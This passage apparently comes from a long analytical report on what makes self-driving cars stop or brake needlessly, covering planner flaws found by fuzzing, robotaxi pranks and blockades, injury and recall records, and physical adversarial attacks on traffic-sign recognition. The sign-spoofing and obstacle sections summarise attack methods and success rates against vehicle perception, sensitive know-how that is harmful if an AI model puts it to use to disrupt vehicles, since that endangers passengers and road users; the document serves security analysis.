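Some evidence suggests that commercial planners have similar flaws. Two separately written systems made the same mistake about roadside objects, which suggests that cautious engineers can easily make it. Baidu also runs a robotaxi service, although its cars may not use the same code as the public version of Apollo. Wan and colleagues point to a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected a planning error, but nobody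 outside Waymo could confirm it.

The main reason for doubt is that bins, parked bicycles and people waiting at crossings are so common in cities that a robotaxi that stopped permanently for them would rarely finish a journey, and its operator would notice within days. A service as large as Waymo's has very likely fixed the simplest flaws in the table, if it ever had them. Rarer combinations of objects could still cause needless stops, but an attacker without the code would have to find them by trial and error on public roads.

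A stop that is permanent in a simulator also need not be permanent on the road, because a robotaxi can call for help, though that help may be slow. In the Waymo video, the car contacted remote operators twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come out.

### Fixes and the developers' response

Wan and colleagues think a simple patch could fix the programming mistake. The other eight flaws are harder to fix because their causes are also safety features. Reducing Apollo's margin from 0.4 m to 0.29 m would let the car through a 2.7 m lane, but developers may have had good reason to choose the larger margin.

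The team's main suggestion is to vary the margin with speed. A car needs less clearance at walking pace, so it could slow down, recalculate the space and creep past. This seems the right approach for roadside objects because it removes the permanent stop without making the car pass a box quickly at close range, though someone could still use an object to slow a car down. Wan and colleagues caution that the margin would also have to account for the car's size and the state of the road, and they leave the design to future work.

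The study also proposes detecting suspicious arrangements of objects. This is less promising, because planning mostly doesn't depend on whether someone left an object there on purpose. A suspicious box is as solid as any other, so the car should proceed if there is enough room and stop if there isn't. Qi Alfred Chen, who co-wrote the study, says in an article Route Fifty republished from the news site Futurity that vehicles can't distinguish objects left by accident from those left on purpose.

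Wan and colleagues informed 24 companies that develop self-driving vehicles, according to slides on the study. Chen (2023), in *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems*, reported that disclosures had prompted more than 30 companies to start investigations. That figure also covers his group's other work, including attacks on sensors and lane detection, and the companies that investigated did not necessarily find the flaw in their own cars. Neither Baidu nor Autoware's developers appear to have published a response to the PlanFuzz findings, so it is unclear which of the nine flaws they have fixed.

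### Newer tests and learned planners

Later testing tools have made such flaws easier to find and diagnose. Wan (2025), in *Automatic discovery and diagnosis of security and safety defects*, added a program that traces a failure to its cause and reported that it saves more than 98.5 percent of the manual work. Roberts, Teply and colleagues (2025), in *FuzzSense*, combined several fuzzing tools in a framework that doesn't need access to a system's internal code, and used it to find vulnerabilities in the newer Autoware. This approach would suit commercial software better than PlanFuzz does, if a company allowed outsiders to run it.

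Neither that framework nor *SafePlanner* (2026), another fuzzing tool for Apollo, focuses on over-caution. *SafePlanner* searches for hazardous behaviour by the planner and notes that planning failures often emerge over several frames, which makes the faulty step hard to isolate. Testers can recognise a collision more easily than a needless stop, so over-caution has probably received less attention than it deserves.

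The larger change since 2022 is in the planners. Wan and colleagues regarded planners that learn from examples as experimental and aimed PlanFuzz at handwritten rules. A learned planner has no line of code that adds 0.4 m beside a box, so it can't contain the flaw in the same form. A planning invariant would still apply, because it concerns only what the car does. PlanFuzz's search would need a different measure of progress, and the team suggests the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input alters the output.

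Learned planners have other weaknesses. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists several shortcuts that earlier research had found, such as copying the previous action of the driver the model learned to imitate. A planner that does this could plausibly stay stopped because it had just been stopped, even with no obstacle in its way.

A learned shortcut can also make a planner drive too aggressively. In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), researchers rotated a simulated car while it steered around an obstacle. In all four scenarios, once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, the model's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. Its training examples contained only successful manoeuvres, so it had learned to finish any overtaking move it had begun, even with traffic in the way. Such a car might therefore not stop for a harmless object.

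Other learned planners can handle situations in which Apollo got stuck. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) includes a simulated example in which a construction vehicle blocks the lane. The model waits for oncoming traffic to clear, passes in the opposite lane and returns to its own. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the example as an illustration, and one successful pass is little evidence of how often the model would hesitate.

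Engineers can also reintroduce handwritten margins when they add a safety check to a learned planner. The emergency brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues added to their model responds only to objects within 1.3 m to either side of the planned path. The edge of a 2.7 m lane is 1.35 m from the centre, so if the car were perfectly centred, a box just outside the lane would be about 5 cm beyond the brake's limit. With a slightly wider limit, or a car a little off-centre, the box could count as an obstacle.

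## Pranks, blockades and unexplained hard braking on public roads

A video that circulated in September 2026 shows a man hiding behind a pole beside a street and then jumping out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped. The man ran alongside it, crossed back into the road, and later appeared to try the same thing twice more. According to Carscoops' *PSA*, an article about the video, the car stopped each time, including the last, when he didn't step into the street.

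If that description is right, the man made the car stop the last time with a feint. Stopping was reasonable, since someone who has just jumped out may well do it again. But we can't tell from a video whether Tesla's software used his earlier behaviour or would have stopped for anyone who moved sharply towards the road.

The video also doesn't show whether the car braked hard. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, says the scene took place in Austin, Texas, in daylight, but neither account gives the car's speed or its distance from the man. At 30 km/h, a car with a half-second delay needs about 9 m for a hard stop and 16 m for a gentle one. If the man jumped out 20 m ahead of a car at that speed, it could have braked so gently that a passenger might barely have noticed.

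Three stops in three attempts are also consistent with a true stopping rate as low as 37 percent, at the same confidence level as before. Even that bound is valid only if the attempts were independent, and they weren't, because after the first one the man was probably in view and the car was probably moving slowly.

People had been doing this to robotaxis for years. Herger recalls a series of videos from Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, that showed people jumping in front of its cars to test them, sometimes late at night and apparently drunk. The videos are good evidence that Cruise had this problem repeatedly, but Vogt had little reason to publish a failure, so they are a poor guide to how reliably the cars stopped.

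### Holding a car in place

Keeping a stationary robotaxi from leaving is easier than stopping a moving one. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and asked the woman inside for her phone number. She told The Autopian that the car had already stopped at a red light when the first man walked up (*Creeps Block A Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside*). PCMag's *Men Stall Waymo Driverless Car to Catcall Female Passenger Inside* (2024) reports that the car stayed where it was although the light was green.

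The car's perception and planning worked correctly here. The men were real and in the way, and the car had no acceptable way to make them move. A human driver wouldn't have run them over either, but could have edged forward, honked or reversed. The men would have had to guess what the driver would do next.

One user who shared the Cybercab video on X argued that it is probably a design flaw that a robotaxi can't get away from someone who means harm. The passenger's fear in the Waymo case makes this a serious complaint. But a car that pushes past people who threaten its passengers would have to distinguish them from people who are confused, drunk or unable to move, and a mistake could kill someone. Reversing or steering around the person would be safer where there is room.

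In July 2023 a San Francisco protest group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video encouraging people to immobilise empty Waymo and Cruise cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which didn't require anyone to stay in the road. Fortune (2023) reports that the group complained that the cars blocked buses, emergency vehicles and ordinary traffic. The group called the campaign the "Week of Cone" and timed it for when the California Public Utilities Commission was considering whether to let both companies expand.

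A cone on the bonnet differs from an obstacle in the road because it moves with the car. If the software treats the cone as something directly ahead, the car can't clear it by driving forward or steering. That could explain why the cars didn't move, though they may instead have had a sensible rule against driving with an unknown object attached. Either way, the protest shows that a simple object can keep a parked or waiting car from moving. It isn't evidence about hard braking, since nobody can put a cone on a car travelling at speed.

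SFist's *Pranksters Claim They Can Stop Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones* (2023) pointed out that it is contradictory to protest against blocked streets by making cars block them. The same article suggested that the pranksters might be helping the companies by exposing a weakness that people with worse intentions could also find. This is a fair reason to publicise the weakness, but publicising it doesn't require a whole campaign.

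Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos* (2026) describes a later prank that used no obstacle. Riley Walz got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at once. The cars gathered there, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. Computer-security specialists call this a denial-of-service attack because it floods a system with more requests than it can handle. The weakness was in how Waymo dispatched its cars, so better sensors or braking software wouldn't have helped.

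#### The missing dummy

No published report appears to describe anyone using a dummy or mannequin to stop a robotaxi in traffic. The Tesla owners who drove at mannequins on residential streets were testing driver assistance in their own cars. The man who halted Waymo cars was spoofing a sign by wearing a stop-sign T-shirt, according to CarExpert's *How a T-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*.

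This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a gentle stop for a mannequin would leave no crash report and would probably become public only if someone posted a video. Pranksters can also more easily step into the road themselves, which needs no preparation, presents every sensor with a real person and lets them leave at once. The main advantage of a dummy is that a car can hit it without hurting anyone, but the risk of injury evidently didn't deter the people in these videos.

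### Test drivers hurt by their own cars

Robotaxis also brake hard when nobody is trying to make them. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported on injury records for test drivers, who sit in the cars to supervise the software. It had obtained the records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator.

Other outlets' summaries of the findings differ slightly. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries across Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* gives a consistent figure of "upwards of 20". Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* refers to dozens of injuries in the last year alone, and dates TechCrunch's report to September, although Gizmodo had covered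 it on 30 August. SlashGear's figure is the most specific and probably the most accurate.

Even so, 24 isn't a count of false stops. Gizmodo notes that some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots. One driver was hurt when a Waymo car unexpectedly reversed and the spinning steering wheel bent his hand. Engadget reports that hard braking was the most common cause of injury, but some of that braking was justified.

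A Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work, the longest absence mentioned in these reports. That stop was probably correct. BGR reports that a Waymo driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days after unexplained braking. The causes differ, so these were probably separate incidents.

The Phoenix injury was one of 11 that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported for 2025. At least two of the others also followed hard braking for no clear reason. BGR suggests that the software may have perceived an obstacle that wasn't there. This is plausible, but "no clear reason" in an injury record may mean only that the driver saw no reason. A car's roof sensors can detect a cyclist behind a parked van before the driver can, and an employer filling in an injury form has little need to check what the car detected.

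Zoox's test drivers described two other sources of sudden stops. Their modified Toyota Highlanders sometimes braked for road debris that didn't exist. At other times an internal fault, which the drivers called a "nogo", shut down the whole driving system, and the car stopped abruptly even at high speed. These shutdowns don't come from misreading the road, so a bystander couldn't cause one with a dummy or a picture. Such faults can also affect many cars at once, as in Wuhan, China, where a system malfunction halted at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget.

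Waymo responded to the report by citing tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had covered. Both replies are reasonable, but neither company matched its mileage to the period and places in the injury records, so nobody outside the companies can calculate an injury rate from the 24 injuries.

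The risk to passengers is even harder to estimate. Test drivers spend whole shifts in cars that may be running unreleased software, so they should experience more hard stops than ordinary riders do. But OSHA's records cover only workers, so injured passengers wouldn't appear in them. The injuries show that a needless stop can hurt someone inside the car even if the car hits nothing.

### Zoox's recall

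The clearest official finding of unnecessary hard braking by a driverless system concerns Amazon-owned Zoox. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after two Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists hit them from behind and were injured (Shepardson and Sophia, Reuters, 2025).

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the investigation, concludes that hard braking by Zoox's software contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user (a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), and three caused injuries.

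Zoox identified two faults. In the first, the software could brake unnecessarily hard when the vehicle had just received a green light and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In the second, the software could wrongly predict a collision and brake when a cyclist or motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. Braking in that situation makes a rear-end collision more likely. The cyclists and motorcyclists were real in both cases, and nothing suggests that the sensors misplaced them. The software erred in predicting what they would do or in choosing a response, much as Apollo did in the junction flaws that Wan and colleagues found.

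Someone on a bicycle could therefore have made a Zoox vehicle brake hard without intending to. It is less clear whether someone could have done it on purpose, because neither the recall notice nor the closing document states how often these situations led to hard braking. Zoox wrote that the software "may have" reacted this way.

Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, although NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) says that the company had already updated all the affected driverless vehicles by 7 November 2024. Zoox told the regulator that there had been no further occurrences, and that it agreed to the recall in light of NHTSA's position and for transparency.

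NHTSA accepted data from Zoox as showing that the update had resolved these incidents, but test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. Both accounts can be true, because the recall addressed two specific situations, while the drivers described falsely detected debris and system shutdowns. The accounts suggest that a company can fix the causes of hard braking it has found while others remain.

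### Tesla's phantom braking

The inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance covered far more cars and ended without a recall. Owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that their cars slowed suddenly on clear motorways, a problem drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records 354 complaints over the nine months before the agency opened its investigation on 16 February 2022. NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter that the number had reached 758 by 4 May.

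Complaints rose from about 9 a week before the investigation opened to about 37 a week over the next eleven weeks. Publicity probably prompted many owners to report earlier incidents. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, notes that complaints rose around public events such as the opening of the investigation and media coverage of it. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that were meant to reduce unexpected slowing, so the cars' behaviour alone would not be expected to produce more complaints.

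By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reported incidents. After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 incidents among about 695,000 cars. (The closing document lists 314 complaints when the investigation opened, not 354, and gives no reason for the difference.) NHTSA identified no collisions or injuries.

A typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds at motorway speed. Losing 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of both ranges, is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², only a little harder than a gentle stop. The cars stayed in their lanes and kept moving, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Almost none of these 25,900 incidents would therefore count as a forced stop.

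Many drivers reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Radar could have helped to rule out shadows as obstacles, and some of Tesla's data fitted the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The evidence suggests that removing the radar caused the problem, but NHTSA does not say so, and complaints began to climb only in November 2021, several months after the switch.

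Reports from these cars have since fallen, to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Better software probably explains much of the decline, though owners may also have grown used to the behaviour or stopped reporting it. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard, but said the closure was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect.

The agency also stressed that phantom braking was separate from AEB, which the Teslas ran at the same time. False activations of AEB appear to be rarer and more dangerous. In an investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport, NHTSA had 475 reports for about 295,000 vehicles by early 2025, or 1.6 per thousand, compared with 37 per thousand for the Teslas. The Honda reports included three crashes with eight injuries.

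NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries in the Honda CR-V and Accord that may relate to the alleged defect. Injury incidents outnumber crashes, so some people were presumably hurt when the car braked without hitting anything, as the robotaxi test drivers were. Owners' reports are allegations, and carmakers may count them differently, so the exact ratios mean little. The contrast is likely because automatic emergency braking brakes much harder and leaves a driver less time to overrule it.

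### Why these records can't give a success rate

Suppose that a trick stops cars in half of all attempts, and that people are ten times as likely to post a video when it works. If r is the true success rate, and people post successes with probability a and failures with probability b, the share of successes among the videos is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

If the trick worked half the time and people were ten times as likely to post a success as a failure, viewers would see it work 91 percent of the time. If the people filming wanted the car to fail to stop, and were ten times as likely to post those failures, the trick would appear to work only 9 percent of the time. Both biases probably affected the videos of Teslas and mannequins.

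Failed attempts to stop a robotaxi also differ in how much attention they attract. A crash with a prankster would make the news and the company would have to report it, but a video of the car steering around him would attract little interest. The missing videos therefore probably show cars that handled the situation smoothly, and their absence makes robotaxis look easier to stop than they are.

Injury and crash records leave out harmless stops, and they can also miss injuries and collisions. Engadget says TechCrunch acknowledged that its data were incomplete, largely because OSHA requires employers to report only certain injuries. One of Zoox's four collisions didn't meet the threshold for NHTSA's crash-reporting order, and the agency learned of it only by asking the company for more information.

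In response to that request, Zoox gave NHTSA descriptions of hard-braking events that its software had commanded, selected by measures such as the rate of deceleration. NHTSA's closing document doesn't include the number of events. Every robotaxi company could presumably provide better data by producing a similar list and adding the distance driven and whether anything was in the way. No public source counts the attempts to stop robotaxis or how many of those attempts failed.

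### Whether pedestrians will take advantage

Economists and planners have approached the missing number by asking how many people would want to make such attempts. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, modelled the question in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) as a game of chicken at a crosswalk. Each side would prefer to go first but would much rather wait than collide.

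A simplified version of the argument shows what changes when the driver is software. A pedestrian who steps out gains a little time, g, if the car yields, and suffers a very large loss, L, if it doesn't. If q is the probability that the car fails to yield, stepping out is worthwhile only when

q < g/(g + L).

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian needs to be more than 99.9999 percent sure that the car will stop before stepping out. Pedestrians can rarely be that sure of a human driver, who might be looking at a phone. They could be much closer to that certainty with a driverless car that always yields. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could behave with impunity around such cars. City streets might then become friendlier to pedestrians, or the cars might become so slow in busy areas that fewer people would want to use them.

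A company can't easily solve this by making its cars more assertive. Pedestrians would be deterred only if they believed the car might not stop, and no company could defend a car that didn't stop for them. Because a car should brake even when the probability of hitting someone is very small, other people can safely rely on it to brake.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that q becomes small enough. Even a cautious car can't yield to someone who steps out inside its stopping distance, and it may fail to detect a person at night. In ordinary traffic, a pedestrian also has to recognise that the car is driverless and watch for human drivers in the next lane.

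An early field experiment found little sign of people exploiting a car that looked driverless. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid the driver inside a car-seat costume and observed 67 people who met the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People generally dealt with the car smoothly. The main exception was when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

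That is only modest evidence against Millard-Ball. His prediction depends on people learning from experience that the cars always stop, and these people were encountering one for the first time. Residents of San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin have had far longer to learn. A better test would compare how often they step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars at the same crossings. For now, the low rate of rear-end collisions in the IIHS data is a rough sign that people don't often force robotaxis to brake suddenly.

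The videos of Cruise cars and the Cybercab show that some people do exploit the cars' caution, but for amusement or an audience rather than to save a few seconds. This makes g larger for a prankster, who may also underestimate L. For someone who uses a dummy, L is almost zero, because the car would hit the dummy and not its owner. That person would not be deterred by the fear of being run over, which keeps most pedestrians on the kerb even when they expect a car to yield. The remaining deterrents would be the chance of getting caught and concern for whoever is in the car or behind it.

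## How well spoofed road signs work

In 2017 and 2018, Kevin Eykholt and other American researchers showed that a few printed stickers on a stop sign could make image-recognition software mistake it for another sign or miss it, although a driver could still recognize it. No car had acted on the software's mistakes, but news reports warned that stickers could confuse self-driving cars.

The first of these experiments used a classifier, which identifies the sign in a picture that shows little else. A self-driving car needs a detector, which must find the sign in a whole street scene, and find it again in every frame as the car approaches.

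The original sticker method still works on ordinary classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested such stickers on a real 35 mph sign, photographed from four distances, all under 5 m. Four classifiers named the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 with the paper's proposed defence.

Researchers have since found many other ways to fool sign-recognition software. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists reflected sunlight, shadows and patches that work only at night. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports that infrared light, which people can't see, often made classifiers misread a real 30 km/h sign from 5 to 20 m away. However, software that mislabels a sign in a photograph won't necessarily make a car act wrongly.

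There are two kinds of sign spoofing. An appearing attack makes a car detect a false sign, and only this kind can force a stop. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real sign, so it may enter a junction without slowing.

### Hiding signs from four production cars

Earlier studies had each tried these attacks on at most one production car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested hiding attacks on four, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. To protect the manufacturers, the paper lists five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four it tested or how each one did.

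One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The team reproduced three published attack methods. Because carmakers keep their recognition software secret, the researchers designed each attack against two publicly available detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

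The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when a driver would have needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

| Attack method | Success on unfamiliar software in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
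| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 |

The other 28 combinations had no effect, so the overall success rate was 6.67 percent. The method with the best published record failed every time, even though its inventors had reported success against a production car.

Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign, and each worked in three out of three runs. None of the attacks worked on the car's speed-limit function. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned stop-sign detection to avoid false alarms, or may have been using an older model, but they couldn't inspect the software.

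Three runs are too few to establish a success rate for any one combination, since even three failures are consistent with a true rate as high as 63 percent. The team argues that it can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because the runs all agreed, but an exact binomial interval doesn't require the results to vary. The 28 unsuccessful combinations provide much stronger evidence together. If they all had the same success rate, 84 failures in a row would put it below about 4 percent.

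The drop from 51.6 to 6.67 percent exaggerates how much harder production cars are to fool than laboratory software, because the two figures measure different things. The original papers mostly reported the share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues scored each approach to a sign as a whole, and a car that misses the sign in half the frames may still display it.

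Their claim that the results apply to at least 33.2 percent of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023 is also too strong. The figure includes sales from all five candidate brands, one of which they didn't test, and they assume that every model from a brand behaves like the one they drove.

### How a car remembers a sign

The team noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it was out of sight. To investigate, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They waited 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past where the sign had been.

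Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every run, even after a full minute, and the fourth never did. The speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the empty spot, and the stop sign stayed on the display until the car had gone by. Wang and colleagues call this behaviour spatial memorization, because the car discards the sign after passing its location rather than after a fixed time. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object in memory for less than three seconds.

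Memory makes a sign harder to hide and a false sign easier to plant. Suppose a car has n separate moments at which it could detect a sign and commit it to memory, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability p. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, because one correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. Its chance of success is

pⁿ

An appearing attack has to succeed only once. It fails only if it fails at every moment, so its chance of success is

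1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time at each moment succeeds overall only 35 percent of the time, because it has to work at every one. An appearing attack has to work only once, so a 10 percent chance at each moment gives it a 65 percent chance overall. Over five moments with a 50 percent chance at each, hiding succeeds about 3 percent of the time and appearing about 97 percent.

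The number of moments depends on distance and speed. If the car can detect a sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorise what it detects, then

n = d/(vt)

A slower car therefore has more chances to detect a sign. If it can detect one from 50 m and needs a second to memorise it, it has about 22 chances at 5 mph but only four or five at 25 mph. A hiding attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time at each chance would then work on about 10 percent of approaches at 5 mph and 62 percent at 25 mph. By the team's formula, the slow tests on the car park roof probably made hiding look harder than it would be on a street.

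These formulas are a simplification because they treat success at one moment as independent of success at the next. The sticker, the light and the software stay the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works at 30 m will often work at 25 m too. If every moment in an approach had the same outcome, hiding and appearing attacks would both succeed with probability p, however many moments there were. The true figure is therefore probably between 35 and 90 percent for the 90 percent hiding attack, and between 10 and 65 percent for the 10 percent appearing attack. In the road tests, every combination worked in either all three runs or none, which also suggests that the outcome depends more on the match between attack and car than on chance at each moment.

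A full calculation must also account for how p changes with distance. Wang and colleagues printed the published attacks, tested them outdoors against laboratory detectors over a distance of 30 m, and applied their formulas at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. When the attacker knew the detector, the RP2 stickers hid a stop sign in 57 percent of frames on average but in only 10 percent between 5 and 10 m. The low rate at that range reduced the estimated success over a whole approach to about 7 percent.

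The same calculation reverses the ranking of the two SIB attacks. When the attacker knew the detector, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 45 percent, compared with 88 percent for the appearing attack. Against unfamiliar detectors, the estimates were 12 percent for hiding and 64 percent for appearing.

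Whether memory explains why so many attacks failed on the production cars is less clear. The car without spatial memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, so something else must have protected it, and the car that was fooled had spatial memory. The attacks may simply have transferred badly to software they weren't designed for, but four cars are too few to support a firm conclusion. The evidence that memory exists in these cars is strong, and the argument that it favours false signs is sound, but how much it contributed to the 6.67 percent is unknown.

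### False signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. Two members of the team later worked on *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested false signs on two production cars. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector mistakes for a particular sign.

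The team drove each car past a printed picture ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory, so that an early success couldn't carry over to later runs. One car could not recognise stop signs, so the researchers used a false 5 km/h speed limit, and also tested a false "children crossing" sign with one of the cars. The false signs appeared on the displays in 97 percent of runs.

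This fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the attack method, the cars and most of the signs also changed. The new pictures were also better at fooling detectors. In outdoor recordings, the detector used to design them reported the false speed limit in at least 96 percent of frames in every light condition. It reported the false stop sign less often, in 85 percent of frames in sunshine and 48 percent at night.

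The 97 percent is a detection rate, and neither study measured whether a production car braked. In many cars, sign recognition only informs the driver, who would presumably disregard a 5 km/h limit on a main road. Such a sign could slow a car that adjusts its speed to the signs it detects, but a supervising driver could still override the car.

Ma and colleagues used only simulation to test whether a car would stop. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs, but never for false signs made by earlier methods. They attribute the difference to distance, since in outdoor tests detectors recognised their picture from 30 m away, but recognised one made with SIB, an earlier method, only from about 15 m.

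The appearing formula counts detections at every distance equally, but a car can act only on those that come early enough. At 50 km/h, a car that first detects a stop sign at 15 m can't stop before reaching it. From 30 m, with a half-second delay, it would need to brake at about 4.2 m/s², harder than in a gentle stop but well short of emergency braking.

The pictures can fool a sign detector without fooling most people. In a survey of 121 people, only 21 percent thought the new images contained a real sign, and 41 percent thought they were likely to appear in daily life. In another test, removing the word "STOP" cut the share of people who recognised the sign to 19 percent, but the detector still reported a stop sign in 82 percent of images because it depended more on shape and colour. A driver might therefore not know why the car had displayed a sign.

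### A stop sign on a T-shirt

The best-known false sign was a picture of a stop sign on a T-shirt, and it needed no special pattern. Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, wore the shirt beside the road in 2024 as Waymo robotaxis approached. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 5 May.

In the first video, Carr came out from behind parked cars and revealed the shirt, and a robotaxi stopped. Viewers reasonably objected that the car might have been yielding to him because he seemed about to step into traffic. A robotaxi should slow for anyone who emerges from between parked cars, whatever is on their shirt.

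Carr responded by repeating the test from the pavement. Waymo cars stopped in three of four further attempts, according to CarExpert. That result is consistent with a true stopping rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent, and Carr chose which attempts to publish.

The objection is weaker when the man stands on the pavement, but it still applies, because a person at the kerb facing an oncoming car may look as if he wants to cross. The test lacked a control in which the same man stood in the same places wearing a plain shirt. The closest evidence is CarExpert's report that the cars drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. A car waiting for a pedestrian would also drive on if he walked away, but it should not do so if he hid the shirt and stayed put. If the cars did drive on in that case, the picture was probably part of the reason they had stopped.

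The waiting is also a clue to how the cars classified the sign. After stopping at an ordinary stop sign, a driver may go once the way is clear. But when a road worker or school crossing guard holds up a stop sign, traffic has to wait until the person lowers it. Carr guessed that the cars had classified him as a construction worker with a sign, which Carscoops found very reasonable. Waymo had not responded to the site's questions.

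If Carr is right, the cars were applying a rule they need, because a robotaxi that ignored stop signs held by people would endanger road crews and schoolchildren. They were wrong to apply it to a stop sign printed on a shirt, but the error is understandable in a car designed to wait rather than drive through roadworks.

The shirt worked less consistently at night. Carscoops suggests it probably reflected less light than a real sign. Lower reflectivity would also help explain why Ma and colleagues' false stop sign did worse in the dark.

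The videos show working robotaxis coming to a complete stop on public roads, whereas the production-car tests recorded only a symbol on a display. But the videos lack controls and measurements, and neither account gives the cars' speed or says that they braked hard. The result is also more than two years old, and Waymo may have changed its software since. The stop sign that Nassi's team hid in a billboard advertisement also stopped a car, but that car had a driver at the wheel.

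### What a map can check

A map of stop signs works well as a defence against hiding attacks. If a car stops whenever its cameras or its map show a stop sign, hiding a sign from the cameras works only if the map is also missing that sign. With a map that omits one stop sign in a hundred, even a perfect hiding attack would work at only one junction in a hundred.

The same rule doesn't protect against a false sign, because the cameras alone are enough to stop the car. To reject false signs, the car would have to ignore any sign that isn't on the map. It would then drive past a newly installed stop sign, temporary signs at roadworks, and the crossing guard outside a school. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues raise the same difficulty in slides for a 2026 conference talk about a different attack. They note that not all signs are static and that a car has to determine which ones are legitimate.

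A cautious company would therefore probably use its map mainly to catch missing signs. Like spatial memory, this makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car, but not much harder to fool the car with a fake one.

Companies publish little about how their cars resolve such conflicts. Waymo makes detailed maps of the areas it serves, which presumably showed no stop sign where Carr was standing. If his shirt caused the stops, the lack of a mapped sign did not prevent them. That is reasonable if the software took him for a road worker, since maps don't show road workers.

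Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power cut, but so many asked for confirmation that the replies fell behind and the waiting cars added to congestion. The statement isn't about signs and doesn't mention maps, but a car could presumably ask about a doubtful stop sign in the same way.

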